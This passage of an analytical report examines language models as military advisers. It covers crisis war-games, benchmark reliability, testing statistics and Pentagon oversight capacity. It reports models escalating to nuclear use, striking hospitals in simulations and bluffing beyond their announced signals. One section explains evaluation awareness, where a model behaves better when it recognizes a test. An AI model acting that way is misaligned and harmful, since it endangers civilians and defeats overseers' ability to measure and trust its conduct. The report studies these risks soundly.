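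Wilcox and Pfaff don't want the Army to give up on the technology. They compare it to tanks and aircraft, which armies underused at first while enthusiasts promised that they would win wars almost unaided. Gemini wrote the commentary's abstract, and one of them lightly edited it. But their point about planning would hold even if the tool had been flawless. They quote Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. If officers learn how to fight a battle by working through the plan, they lose part of the benefit when a machine gives them a perfect one. *From Reliability to Fit*, a later article from the War College, shifts the focus from the model's reliability to how well people and machines adapt together.

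### Two experiments from 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes simulations in which copies of the same language model each controlled one of eight imaginary countries. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to a nuclear strike. Some simulations began with an invasion, some with a cyberattack, and some with no conflict.

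All five models tested showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even in the neutral scenario. They tended to build up their arsenals against one another, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. The escalation came in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. The experiment had no human players, so it can't show that people would have been calmer. The models are now outdated. They included GPT-4, Claude 2, and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

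A companion study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), tested people as well as models. Max Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider worked on both this study and the escalation experiment. *Human vs. Machine* divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and had them advise the American president in a crisis near Taiwan. In the game, a swarm of small Chinese militia vessels confronts an American carrier group. Each team recommends a response and sets rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then uses the weapon whatever the team advised, it misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the team recommends what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game separately, with a single model writing the whole team's discussion.

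This experiment measured how far the models' choices differed from the experts'. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. But GPT-3.5 was more likely than the newer models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the weapon operate fully automatically. Counting matched actions gives every action equal weight, although a president would consider some more important than others.

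After a team had chosen restraint in the first round, the probability that it turned aggressive in the second was 65 percent for human experts, 73 percent for GPT-4 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. The uncertainty is wide enough that GPT-4 and the experts may not have differed. The simulated advisers made short statements and agreed with one another, in what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no statistically significant difference to what the team did. That is a reason to doubt that those models could be used to rehearse against a particular enemy leader. Lamparth and colleagues did expect the discussions to improve in later models.

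### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, a scholar at King's College London, found that models showed far more character as opponents. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne placed their options on a numerical scale that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, at 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the moves. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's move with a more violent one, to represent an accident, without telling the other side.

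The table leaves out games against copies when counting wins.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Claude won by managing its reputation. At low levels of violence, its moves matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Once it reached the nuclear levels, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents never adjusted, although their record of the game showed the pattern. In games without a deadline, its forecasts of the other side's moves were off by an average of 85 points, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. GPT-5.2 was restrained in those games, expected restraint from others, and lost every time. When the scenario set a deadline, it escalated sharply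 and usually won. In two games, the accident rule turned a severe attack or threat by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately once, and no other model did.

The absence of concessions in Payne's games ought to worry a general most. The models made about 650 moves, and none used any of the eight options that gave something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the violence. Kennedy, by contrast, helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to take American missiles out of Turkey. Payne suggests that training may have left models able to learn escalation but not capitulation, or that they treat any concession as fatal to their reputation.

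His games have no human players, so it isn't clear how unusual this is, and 21 games are a small sample. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so it's hard to tell how much of GPT-5.2's transformation the deadline caused. Newer models have since replaced all three. But the results are very hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't do anything resembling strategy.

### Asking the same question five times

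The largest of these studies measures how much a model's advice changes when nothing else does. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. About half ask how far a state should escalate in a crisis, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model advised and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models, five times per model. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and from Scale AI, which makes Donovan and has a commercial interest in how governments buy such tools.

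On questions of escalation, a model's five answers to the same prompt all agreed only 43 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, at 72 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the least, at 25 percent. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others.

The 43 percent sounds worse than it is, because even a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give the same answer all five times on only about 44 percent of prompts (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). But such a model would give at least four matching answers on about 84 percent of prompts, and the real figure was 67 percent. The disagreement must therefore be concentrated in certain prompts, where the models' answers were nearly evenly split. A human adviser might also waver over a close call, but an honest one would say so. An officer who asks a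 model once gets one answer, with no sign that the next might have been different. Asking five times is an easy way to expose the doubt, though it may not resolve it.

Consistency does not prove good judgment, either. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

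The country a model was advising affected its answers more than the added pressure did. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of the answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The gap could reflect bias or a fair reading of how those states behave. Jensen and colleagues say they can't tell which from their design.

### Whether a strategic choice can be wrong

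Jensen and colleagues provide no correct answers, and they decided against collecting expert answers for comparison partly because experts disagree starkly with one another. The designers of the Taiwan game likewise made sure that it had no best move. This makes it hard for skeptics to call a model's escalation a failure, because without a known right choice, nobody can say that the model chose wrongly or calculate an error rate like those available for hallucination.

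The objection is sound for many strategic choices, but it also applies to enthusiasts who call a machine's strategy brilliant, since they have no correct answer to check it against either. Comparing the strategy with what human experts would choose is a poor substitute, because experts have led their countries into disastrous wars. Winning a simulation only shows that a strategy suits the simulation's rules, and under Payne's rules every game had a winner, even those that ended in nuclear war.

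A strategic plan can be wrong because its arithmetic fails, as Donovan's movement times showed, or because it breaks the law. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, accepts that a military decision rarely has one right answer, but counts how often models break clear rules in the law of war. He adapted the design by Rivera and colleagues to an air war among six countries, again with a single model playing all of them. Of the 30 available actions, five were strikes on places with both military and civilian uses, such as a bridge or a port, and five were strikes on civilian sites, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

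Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models. At least one country attacked a civilian site in about two thirds of the simulations with LLaMA-3.1, a third with GPT-4o and a sixth with Gemini-2.5. The simulations averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 such strikes respectively. In each simulation, six countries took up to three actions a turn for 14 turns, or as many as 252 actions in total, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only around 1 or 2 percent of them, though deliberately bombing even one hospital is a war crime.

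The strikes also became more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on real attacks, and the average for strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. He treats these numbers only as rough indicators. Because the models differ, a ministry choosing a supplier is also choosing how much legal risk to accept. All three models are now old, but WARBENCH found violations by a much newer one, Claude Opus 4.6.

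### The case for letting AI shape command decisions

Supporters of AI in command think this caution overlooks what AI could add. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Italian Army major Gallitelli (2025) credits AI with speeding up operations, generating several courses of action and reducing the mental burden on commanders and their staffs, though he also warns against relying on it too much. An article in War on the Rocks goes further, predicting that AI will become strategically astute and truly innovative, and arguing that commanders will then find it harder to understand why a decision is the best one. Demands for a fully understandable explanation will run into practical limits, especially for the most creative ideas. Commanders who insisted on one would presumably have to give up some of the best advice.

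Go professionals study moves by programs that they can't entirely explain. They have good reason to, because the programs have won an enormous number of games under the same rules. A machine strategist would have no comparable record, since wars are few and no two are alike. Even in Go, the program KataGo usually stayed confident of winning until just before the ring trick beat it. A commander who had agreed to follow such advice without understanding it would have had no warning.

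Explanations have limits as evidence, and human intuition is often hard to explain too. But the argument in War on the Rocks is about systems that are already strategically astute. Someone has to establish that a system is astute before that can be a reason to defer to it, and this is harder when the system's reasoning is obscure.

### Planning badly and wanting the wrong things

People who cite the war games tend to run together two different complaints, that a model can't plan and that it wants the wrong outcome. Decision theory keeps them apart. An agent that chooses well picks the action a with the highest value of

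Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to that outcome, and U(o) is how much the agent values it. An agent with poor estimates of P is incompetent. An agent whose U is unacceptable may be very competent indeed.

Suppose two officers agree that shelling a port has a 70 percent chance of making the enemy back down and a 30 percent chance of starting a wider war. Both score an enemy retreat as +1. One scores a wider war as −1, which gives shelling an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so he recommends it. The other scores a wider war as −10, which gives shelling an expected score of 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so she opposes it. They disagree because they score a wider war differently, even though neither has misjudged the enemy.

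In Payne's games without a deadline, the most aggressive model was also the best forecaster and won every match against its rivals. Its escalation is evidence of skill, though it used that skill for ends most governments would reject. GPT-5.2 behaved more as a cautious government might wish, but it was the weaker strategist because it repeatedly underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be. A ministry that picked the least escalatory model might therefore get the one that was worst at predicting what its opponents would do.

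Even GPT-5.2's change in behavior under a deadline doesn't necessarily mean that its values changed. A losing player who shows restraint can hope to recover if the game continues, but when defeat will become final on the next turn, a desperate gamble may be the best move left for a player with the same values. On this reading, the model is more coherent but no safer, because anyone who had watched it only in open-ended crises would have expected it to stay restrained to the end.

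Other results are harder to attribute to either mistaken beliefs or bad values. A model that bombs a hospital may fail to recognize the strike as unlawful, or it may recognize this and give it too little weight. Researchers could find out by asking the model separately whether the strike is legal. Drinkall had his models record their reasons but left the analysis of those reasons for later research. The models that rejected every concession may have had strange values, or may have wrongly believed that any concession would invite attack. The answer options can also make a model look less cooperative than it is. When Jensen and colleagues reran some prompts with "None of the above" as a possible answer, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control cases and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. The original options were only cooperation or refusal, so a model that refused may have done so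 because it could not choose cooperation with conditions.

If language models remained unable to plan, that would be a reason to think a strategic agent is far off. Bad preferences are a reason to keep a system away from command, but a very capable system could still have them. Nearly all the findings about escalation either concern bad preferences or can't be classified, so they support conclusion 3a much better than 3b.

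Preferences might be easier to correct than ability, since they already vary widely between models from different developers, but instructions alone don't reliably correct them. In the Taiwan game, the president's priorities listed protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation third. When Lamparth and colleagues added these priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, possibly because it followed the priorities in the order they were listed. Lamparth and colleagues also warn that further training changes how likely a model is to have a given preference but doesn't guarantee what it will do.

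Researchers could run a better experiment by telling officers and models in advance how many points each outcome is worth, having them face the same opponents, and comparing their scores. Differences in score would then mostly reflect skill. None of these studies did that. Payne's models also played only against other models, so his games can't show how well Claude's bluffing would work on an experienced human commander.

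## Why testing cannot easily establish trust

In Payne's nuclear crisis games, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six that it played against rival models without a deadline. Six wins are weak evidence that it rarely loses, because a player that loses 39 percent of such games would still win six in a row about one time in twenty. Any small test of how often a system fails has this problem, which gets much worse when failures are rare.

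### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, a tester can rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, any failure rate that would have given such a run less than a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of about

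p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 clean trials put the bound at 1 percent, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure along the way raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
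| 1 in 100,000 (Martell's "five nines") | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

Software can put 30,000 questions to a language model overnight, and for some jobs it can also grade the answers, for example by looking up part numbers in a catalog. If experts had to grade them instead, at ten minutes per answer, the grading would take 5,000 hours, or about a month's work for 30 people.

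There have been too few major crises to test on. The Cold War produced only a handful as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, and no two were alike. Researchers can invent more, as Jensen and colleagues did when they turned 151 scenarios about nuclear policy into 9,514 prompts, but prompts built on the same scenario aren't independent. If a model always passed or failed every version of a scenario together, 9,514 answers without a failure would count as only 151, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2 percent instead of 0.03 percent. The actual bound is presumably somewhere between the two.

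The bound also holds only for the mix of cases in the test, and in a war the enemy chooses many of the cases. KataGo could have beaten human professionals 30,000 times in a row and still lost to the ring trick, because none of the professionals would have tried it.

No general has been through 30,000 crises either, but governments trust generals on other evidence, such as a career's worth of decisions, explanations that colleagues can question, and long experience of how people tend to go wrong. A model has a shorter record, and part of that record may come from an earlier version. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the narrow AI the Pentagon has used for years does one task and stays fixed, while generative models do many tasks and change constantly. That makes the practice of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete.

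An update can void a test result because new training changes numbers throughout the network, so testers can't retest only the part that changed. The old result is still some evidence, since successive versions usually agree on most questions. But an earlier test that put the error rate below 1 in 10,000 is no longer much use if the update might have introduced an error in 1 case out of 1,000.

Published tests also become outdated. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark to show that reliability varies by task. Leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of its short factual queries. The benchmark dates from April 2025, 16 months before their article, and the best-informed models have improved a great deal since.

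### Carchidi's case that language models offer no guarantees

Engineers know how steel behaves under load, so they can calculate whether a bridge is safe and confirm the result with a few tests. Vincent Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, cites work by Grote, Genin and Sullivan to explain that this approach doesn't carry over to AI because there is no established theory of how deep neural networks generalize from their training data to new cases. Testers therefore have to find out by trial how a network will behave in those cases.

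Carchidi, a defense industry analyst at Forecast International, wrote this policy report for the New Lines Institute, a think tank. He thinks safety-critical uses, where a failure could harm people or their surroundings, require guaranteed performance. A system with guaranteed performance is accurate, meaning its outputs are right for the intended use, and consistent, meaning the same input always produces the same output. He doesn't think it matters whether the system is "intelligent" or can "reason".

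A system can be consistent or accurate without being both. A broken compass that always points east is consistent but not accurate. A model that usually gives good advice on a crisis is fairly accurate, even if its advice changes on the fifth request. Developers can get close to consistency in Carchidi's narrow sense by removing randomness from how a model picks its words. The model could still answer a slightly reworded question differently, and an officer is more likely to reword a question than to repeat it exactly.

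Carchidi calls language models unreliable for three reasons: their rising benchmark scores haven't brought guarantees, the scores are unstable, and good scores don't reliably carry over to real use.

He bases his argument about guarantees mainly on work by researchers at Arizona State University, who tested models on block-stacking puzzles. GPT-4 solved about 35 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved 97.8 percent of the standard puzzles but only 37.3 percent of an altered and randomized set. It solved 23.6 percent of standard puzzles that took at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that follows rules written by people, solved every puzzle in every version, and did so much faster.

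The comparison is a little unfair, because Fast Downward can only solve problems already translated into its formal language. A language model that can use software could do the translation and then run Fast Downward, combining the model's flexibility with the planner's guarantee. Carchidi wants the U.S. government to spend about $1.5 billion over five years on roughly similar hybrids, known as neuro-symbolic AI. But the planner's guarantee covers only the problem it receives. If the model's translation omits the fact that a bridge is down, the planner may produce a route that crosses it.

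Carchidi quotes critics who made a similar point in 1984, when DARPA was trying to build intelligent weapons from systems with hand-written rules. They warned of a "fundamental limit on their reliability", because designers can't anticipate every situation a machine will meet. They were criticizing the same technology whose guarantees Carchidi admires, and their warning is a reason to expect hybrid systems to help more with supply schedules than with strategy.

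Vendrow and colleagues removed ambiguous questions from old, easy benchmarks so that a perfect score was possible, and found that nearly every model still made simple mistakes on nearly every benchmark. When asked which of two events happened second, three models failed on more than 85 percent of the problems. They mostly chose the first event, sometimes after working out the right order in their reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up numbers that were already whole, particularly when they were close to a prime. A tester would be unlikely to look for an error like that, and a logistics officer might not notice it.

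Other studies changed things that shouldn't affect a score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same small models on different computer hardware, and their scores on a mathematics contest varied by up to 8 percent. The contest has only 30 questions, so that is a difference of two or three answers. Su and colleagues changed only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt. Replacing "!" with "?" lowered a large Llama model's accuracy on a test of common sense by 40 percent, and the large model was more sensitive to the change than the smaller version. With different separators, GPT-4o's best and worst results on a general knowledge test differed by 45.6 percent.

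Carchidi offers less evidence on whether benchmark results carry over to real use. Much of his discussion instead concerns whether people can follow a model's reasoning. The Arizona State researchers trained small models to navigate a grid by imitating the written steps of a path-finding program, and the model that did best had been trained on steps they had deliberately corrupted. This shows that a model's written reasoning can be meaningless even when its answer is right, but not that the reasoning of large commercial models usually is.

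In December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights flashing. So many needed help at once that they appear to have overwhelmed the company's remote operators. A test that counted failures per trip would have missed this problem because it treats trips as independent, whereas the outage caused many cars to fail together.

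Carchidi concludes that the research behind language models shows no sign of heading toward the reliability he wants. His evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Most of the studies he cites tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and a guarantee is all-or-nothing, so a drop in errors from one in ten to one in a thousand would still fall short. He raises the objection that trends since 2022 point toward meeting safety-critical standards. He replies mainly that funding neuro-symbolic research wouldn't take much money from the rest of the field, which may well be true but doesn't answer the objection.

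### Building a dependable system from undependable parts

Carchidi takes much of his standard from the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's report on machines such as automated vehicles and medical robots. The committee notes that a leading image-recognition program labels 97 percent of pictures correctly, while safety engineering commonly requires no more than one error in a billion. It concludes that existing machine-learning methods can't close this gap by themselves.

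The two numbers measure different things. In aviation, one in a billion usually refers to catastrophic failures per flight hour, and most mislabeled pictures don't cause a catastrophe. The 97 percent figure also comes from a 2019 paper. But the gap is so wide that it would still be very large in a fairer comparison.

Verifying a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone is impractical, since it would take 3 billion clean trials, or 95 years at one per second. Engineers reach such low rates by combining parts. If three independent sensors each fail once in a thousand uses, all three will fail together about once in a billion, and testers can verify each sensor's rate with 3,000 clean trials. But if a dust storm blinds all three once in 10,000 uses, the system will fail at least that often, no matter how good each sensor is.

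The National Academies committee wants engineers to design systems that can handle errors by their machine-learning components. A car can carry radar and lidar in case its camera misreads the road. A component can also output an estimate of its uncertainty, so that the rest of the system can slow down or hand control to a person. The committee admits that software for detecting unfamiliar inputs relies on assumptions about what its training data covered, and that nobody can check those assumptions before deployment.

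A racing drone that learned by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second. But the National Academies committee reports that human champions easily outflew it after the organizers changed the track slightly. Testers could not have predicted this from lap times on the old track, however many they recorded.

The committee assessed the field as of the end of 2024 and did not focus on chatbots, so its findings apply only indirectly to a machine that advises generals. Its method also suits some military jobs much better than others. A second sensor, such as radar, can catch a mistake about whether a vehicle is in the road, but no instrument measures whether an enemy government will back down, so a system that gives strategic advice would lack that kind of check.

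### Models that recognize a test

Testing assumes that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known exception. Their software detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only then. Volkswagen designed the software to do this, but a language model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. Its training text includes descriptions of AI tests, and test scenarios tend to look artificial, with invented company names or a suspiciously easy opportunity to misbehave. A model may recognize a test from these clues, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result.

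Developers have reported signs of evaluation awareness in their own models. They look for it partly by reading a model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test.

A simple model shows how much damage this could do. Suppose an AI agent breaks its orders in a share p of the situations it takes to be real, never breaks them when it recognizes a test, and recognizes a share r of the test cases. The test will then measure a failure rate of

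(1 − r) × p

If p is 1 percent and r is 90 percent, the measured rate is 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true one. Likewise, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials would be evidence about behavior in the field, so the bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Testers don't know r, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. People take more risks in a game than in life, and a model that recognized one of Payne's crises as a simulation might have used nuclear weapons partly because nobody would die. His results could therefore overstate how willing the models would be to escalate in a real crisis. They could also understate it, and we can't tell which from the games alone.

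Some tests are much less affected than others when a model recognizes that it is being tested. If a model doesn't know what a ship is carrying, recognizing the test won't give it the answer. Tests of conduct, such as whether an agent obeys its rules of engagement or reports its own mistakes, are most at risk. For these, researchers can build tests from records of real work, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, and keep checking its behavior after deployment. A military has plenty of real records, though the most useful ones are classified.

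### The Pentagon's capacity to test

All of this takes staff, and the American military has been short of them. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 378 AI uses across the Pentagon as of February. Officials thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The office that Martell once led runs Responsible AI, the department's program for making AI safe and trustworthy. In February it had filled three of the program's ten authorized positions, and officials said it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan were unfinished.

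In the summer of 2025, GAO also asked ten military services and agencies about one AI use each. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and four had not identified any operational risks, EconoTimes reports. GAO cautions that these ten hand-picked cases can't represent all 378, but some obstacles are probably common. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and the Air Force said it could see too little of the data and algorithms behind vendors' proprietary models, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

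The Pentagon also has less time for testing. Its AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, and created a board that can waive testing requirements not imposed by statute. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers should have been removed, but object that nobody has built a replacement. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, the work of making sure that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but assigned it to no office and provided no money. Kane and Chaudhry also expect the haste to be self-defeating, because operators will learn to avoid a model if nobody has worked out how it fails.

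A reasonable argument for deploying early is that a model with a million users gets more realistic trials in a day than any laboratory test could offer. But those trials can be used to measure a failure rate only if someone records which answers were wrong, so the three organizations that didn't know about monitoring may be giving up the main benefit of deploying early.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent check on new weapons, has also shrunk. The defense secretary ordered cuts in May 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian positions that month, 30 in June and 45 by the following January, about half the May figure. The number of programs the office oversees fell by only about a third over the fiscal year, from 265 to 173. The officers who assess individual programs told GAO that they had more programs than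 before, programs outside their expertise, or both, and that the risk of delivering weapons with undocumented shortcomings had grown.

These cuts affect ships and missiles as much as AI, and GAO doesn't attribute any AI failure to them. They matter for AI because it reaches the military partly through fast-track programs. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programs in February 2026, and that its staff feared the services might use the fast track to avoid testing. In December 2025, before the staffing report, GAO had found that the department's testing policies didn't fully follow leading practices for product development.

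A Pentagon system may lack good evidence of reliability because that evidence is impossible to get, like a record of 30,000 crises, or because nobody had the staff or the orders to collect it. Congress could fix the second problem through the budget.

### Proposed measures of readiness

Browne and Bailey want to supplement the military's nine-level technology readiness scale with five criteria for AI. The system's behavior must match its commanders' goals and rules. Test results must justify confidence in the system. Someone must be accountable for it throughout its life. Its training data must suit the mission, and the people who use it must understand its limits. A system has to meet all five criteria, and it can lose its readiness if retraining changes it. The criteria allow for some error, so a commander would decide, for example, whether a 5 percent error rate is tolerable for a given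 job.

That flexibility is sensible, and such a checklist would probably have revealed that there was no rule for verifying the report on the Chinese ship's cargo. The criterion about goals and rules is harder to apply. Browne and Bailey suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing turns up no violations, but even in the best case, n tests without a violation only bound the violation rate at 3/n, and the bound is weaker if the system can recognize a test. They are also writing about narrow AI, such as target recognition, and explicitly leave AGI aside.

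Carchidi wants experts to consider "Autonomy Readiness Levels" for civilian AI that acts on its own in changing conditions. He names two DARPA projects, ASIMOV and Artificial Intelligence Quantified, as related efforts in defense. He also repeats Missy Cummings's complaint that generative AI skipped the middle stages of the military's readiness scale.

*How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat* (Levinson, 2025), written by a Space Force officer, makes the proposal that needs the fewest resources. Each small team would appoint one member, an expert in the team's subject, as a "quality assurance sentinel" who keeps 20 to 50 test cases for each use of AI. The sentinel would rerun them whenever the model or a prompt changes, restore the previous version if quality drops, and approve every output before it enters a briefing.

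Fifty cases are far too few to establish trust. Passing all 50 shows only that a model's failure rate is probably below about 6 percent, and a model that fails once in a hundred cases would pass them all about 60 percent of the time. But Levinson's main aim is to notice when a model gets worse, and the method works well for detecting a large drop. If an update raised the failure rate to 10 percent, the model would have only about a half-percent chance of passing all 50 cases. The sentinel's approval of each output probably does more for safety than the test set, though it takes a person's time for every product.

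### What a failed test proves

Skeptics rightly say that passing a test doesn't make a system trustworthy, but they seldom add that failing one is weak evidence of what the system can't do. The rule for rare failures also applies to rare successes. A model that fails at a task 30 times in a row could still succeed on about one attempt in ten. That rate would be useless in a weapon, but it is enough for a mathematician who can check each attempt with a proof checker.

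Many of the flaws that make good scores unreliable also make bad ones unreliable. If replacing a question mark with an exclamation mark sharply raises a model's accuracy, the lower score did not measure its ability. A model that recognizes a test might perform worse than it otherwise would, as well as better. Donovan's invented movement times came from a model without a calculator, so they were little evidence of what the same model could do with one.

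Evidence of AI failures also goes out of date quickly. In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues found that leading models produced flawed logic and unjustified assumptions when they had to write proofs for problems from the USA Math Olympiad. That July, a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Carchidi discounts the medal because the contest had only six problems in a fairly closed domain. This is a fair objection to using the medal as evidence of reliability, since six problems can't establish a low error rate. But the medal still shows ability, because a model that couldn't write such proofs would not have written several in one sitting.

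The weight of a success or failure therefore depends on the claim. One confirmed success is enough to show that a system can do something at least sometimes, and one serious failure is enough to show that it isn't perfectly dependable, whatever its other results. Skeptics mostly collect failures, which are the right kind of evidence for conclusion 3a, that nobody should give current systems such roles now. Failures are much weaker evidence for 3b, that systems fit for those roles are far off. The burden of proof differs too. An officer can refuse to deploy a system simply because nobody has tested it properly, but the lack of a test is no reason to think that a better system is decades away.

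The same caution applies to enthusiasts, who can't infer from a high score that a model would do well in a war. It also applies to time-horizon measurements, which estimate the length of task a model can complete and depend on which tasks researchers choose.

Failure can still be good evidence of inability if the testers want the model to succeed, give it the tools it would have in use, vary the wording, and allow many attempts. Developers have strong commercial reasons to do this on popular benchmarks, so a score that stays low there for years is evidence that models lack the ability. Military planning has received much less of that effort. The models that failed in WARBENCH and in the crisis simulations were mostly general-purpose products that nobody had tuned for the task. A skeptic who wants to show that machines can't do it would need to test models that had been tuned for it.

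## How errors limit long tasks, and how fast that limit has moved

Even a model tuned for military planning would have to complete a long series of steps that depend on one another, and one mistake can invalidate every later step that relies on it. For example, OpenAI released manuscripts of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. It withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Skeptics can argue from cases like this that AI agents will keep failing at long tasks, however good they look on short ones.

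### Compounding errors and repair

An error rate too small to notice in a single answer can ruin a campaign plan with many steps. If each step fails independently with probability p, the chance that all 100 steps of a plan succeed is (1 − p)^100. The whole plan succeeds about 37 percent of the time if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and about 90 percent of the time if each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time.

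The arithmetic is right, but it treats every error as fatal. Programmers make mistakes all day, and they fix most of them within minutes because the program won't run. If a system notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, the chance of success becomes

(1 − p × (1 − r))^100

If p is 1 percent and r is 90 percent, only one step in 1,000 fails permanently. The plan's chance of success rises from 37 to 90 percent, although the system makes as many mistakes as before.

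| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps, 1% error per step | 100 steps, 5% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.6% |
| Half | 61% | 8% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 61% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 95% |

An agent that errs on 5% of steps but repairs 99% of its errors will finish more often than a much more careful agent that repairs only 90%. So an error rate for single answers, such as a hallucination rate, can't show how well a system will do on a long task.

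But repair depends on noticing the error. OpenAI could withdraw its three manuscripts after a day because people can check a proof line by line, and the mistake had done little damage by then. People also caught the misidentification of the Chinese ship, but only after planes were in the air. An agent that checks its own work may repeat the misreading that caused the mistake, and a bad repair can break something that worked. Researchers can't calculate how often agents recover, so they have to give agents long tasks and count how many they finish.

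### METR's time horizons

Since 2025, the research organization METR has measured how long a task AI agents can complete, using a method that Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced that year in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. METR also reports an 80 percent time horizon.

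METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. According to METR, agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The page also explains that a thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because the problems don't depend on one another. An army that wants to sort a thousand intercepted messages therefore needs an agent that is dependable on short tasks rather than one with a long horizon.

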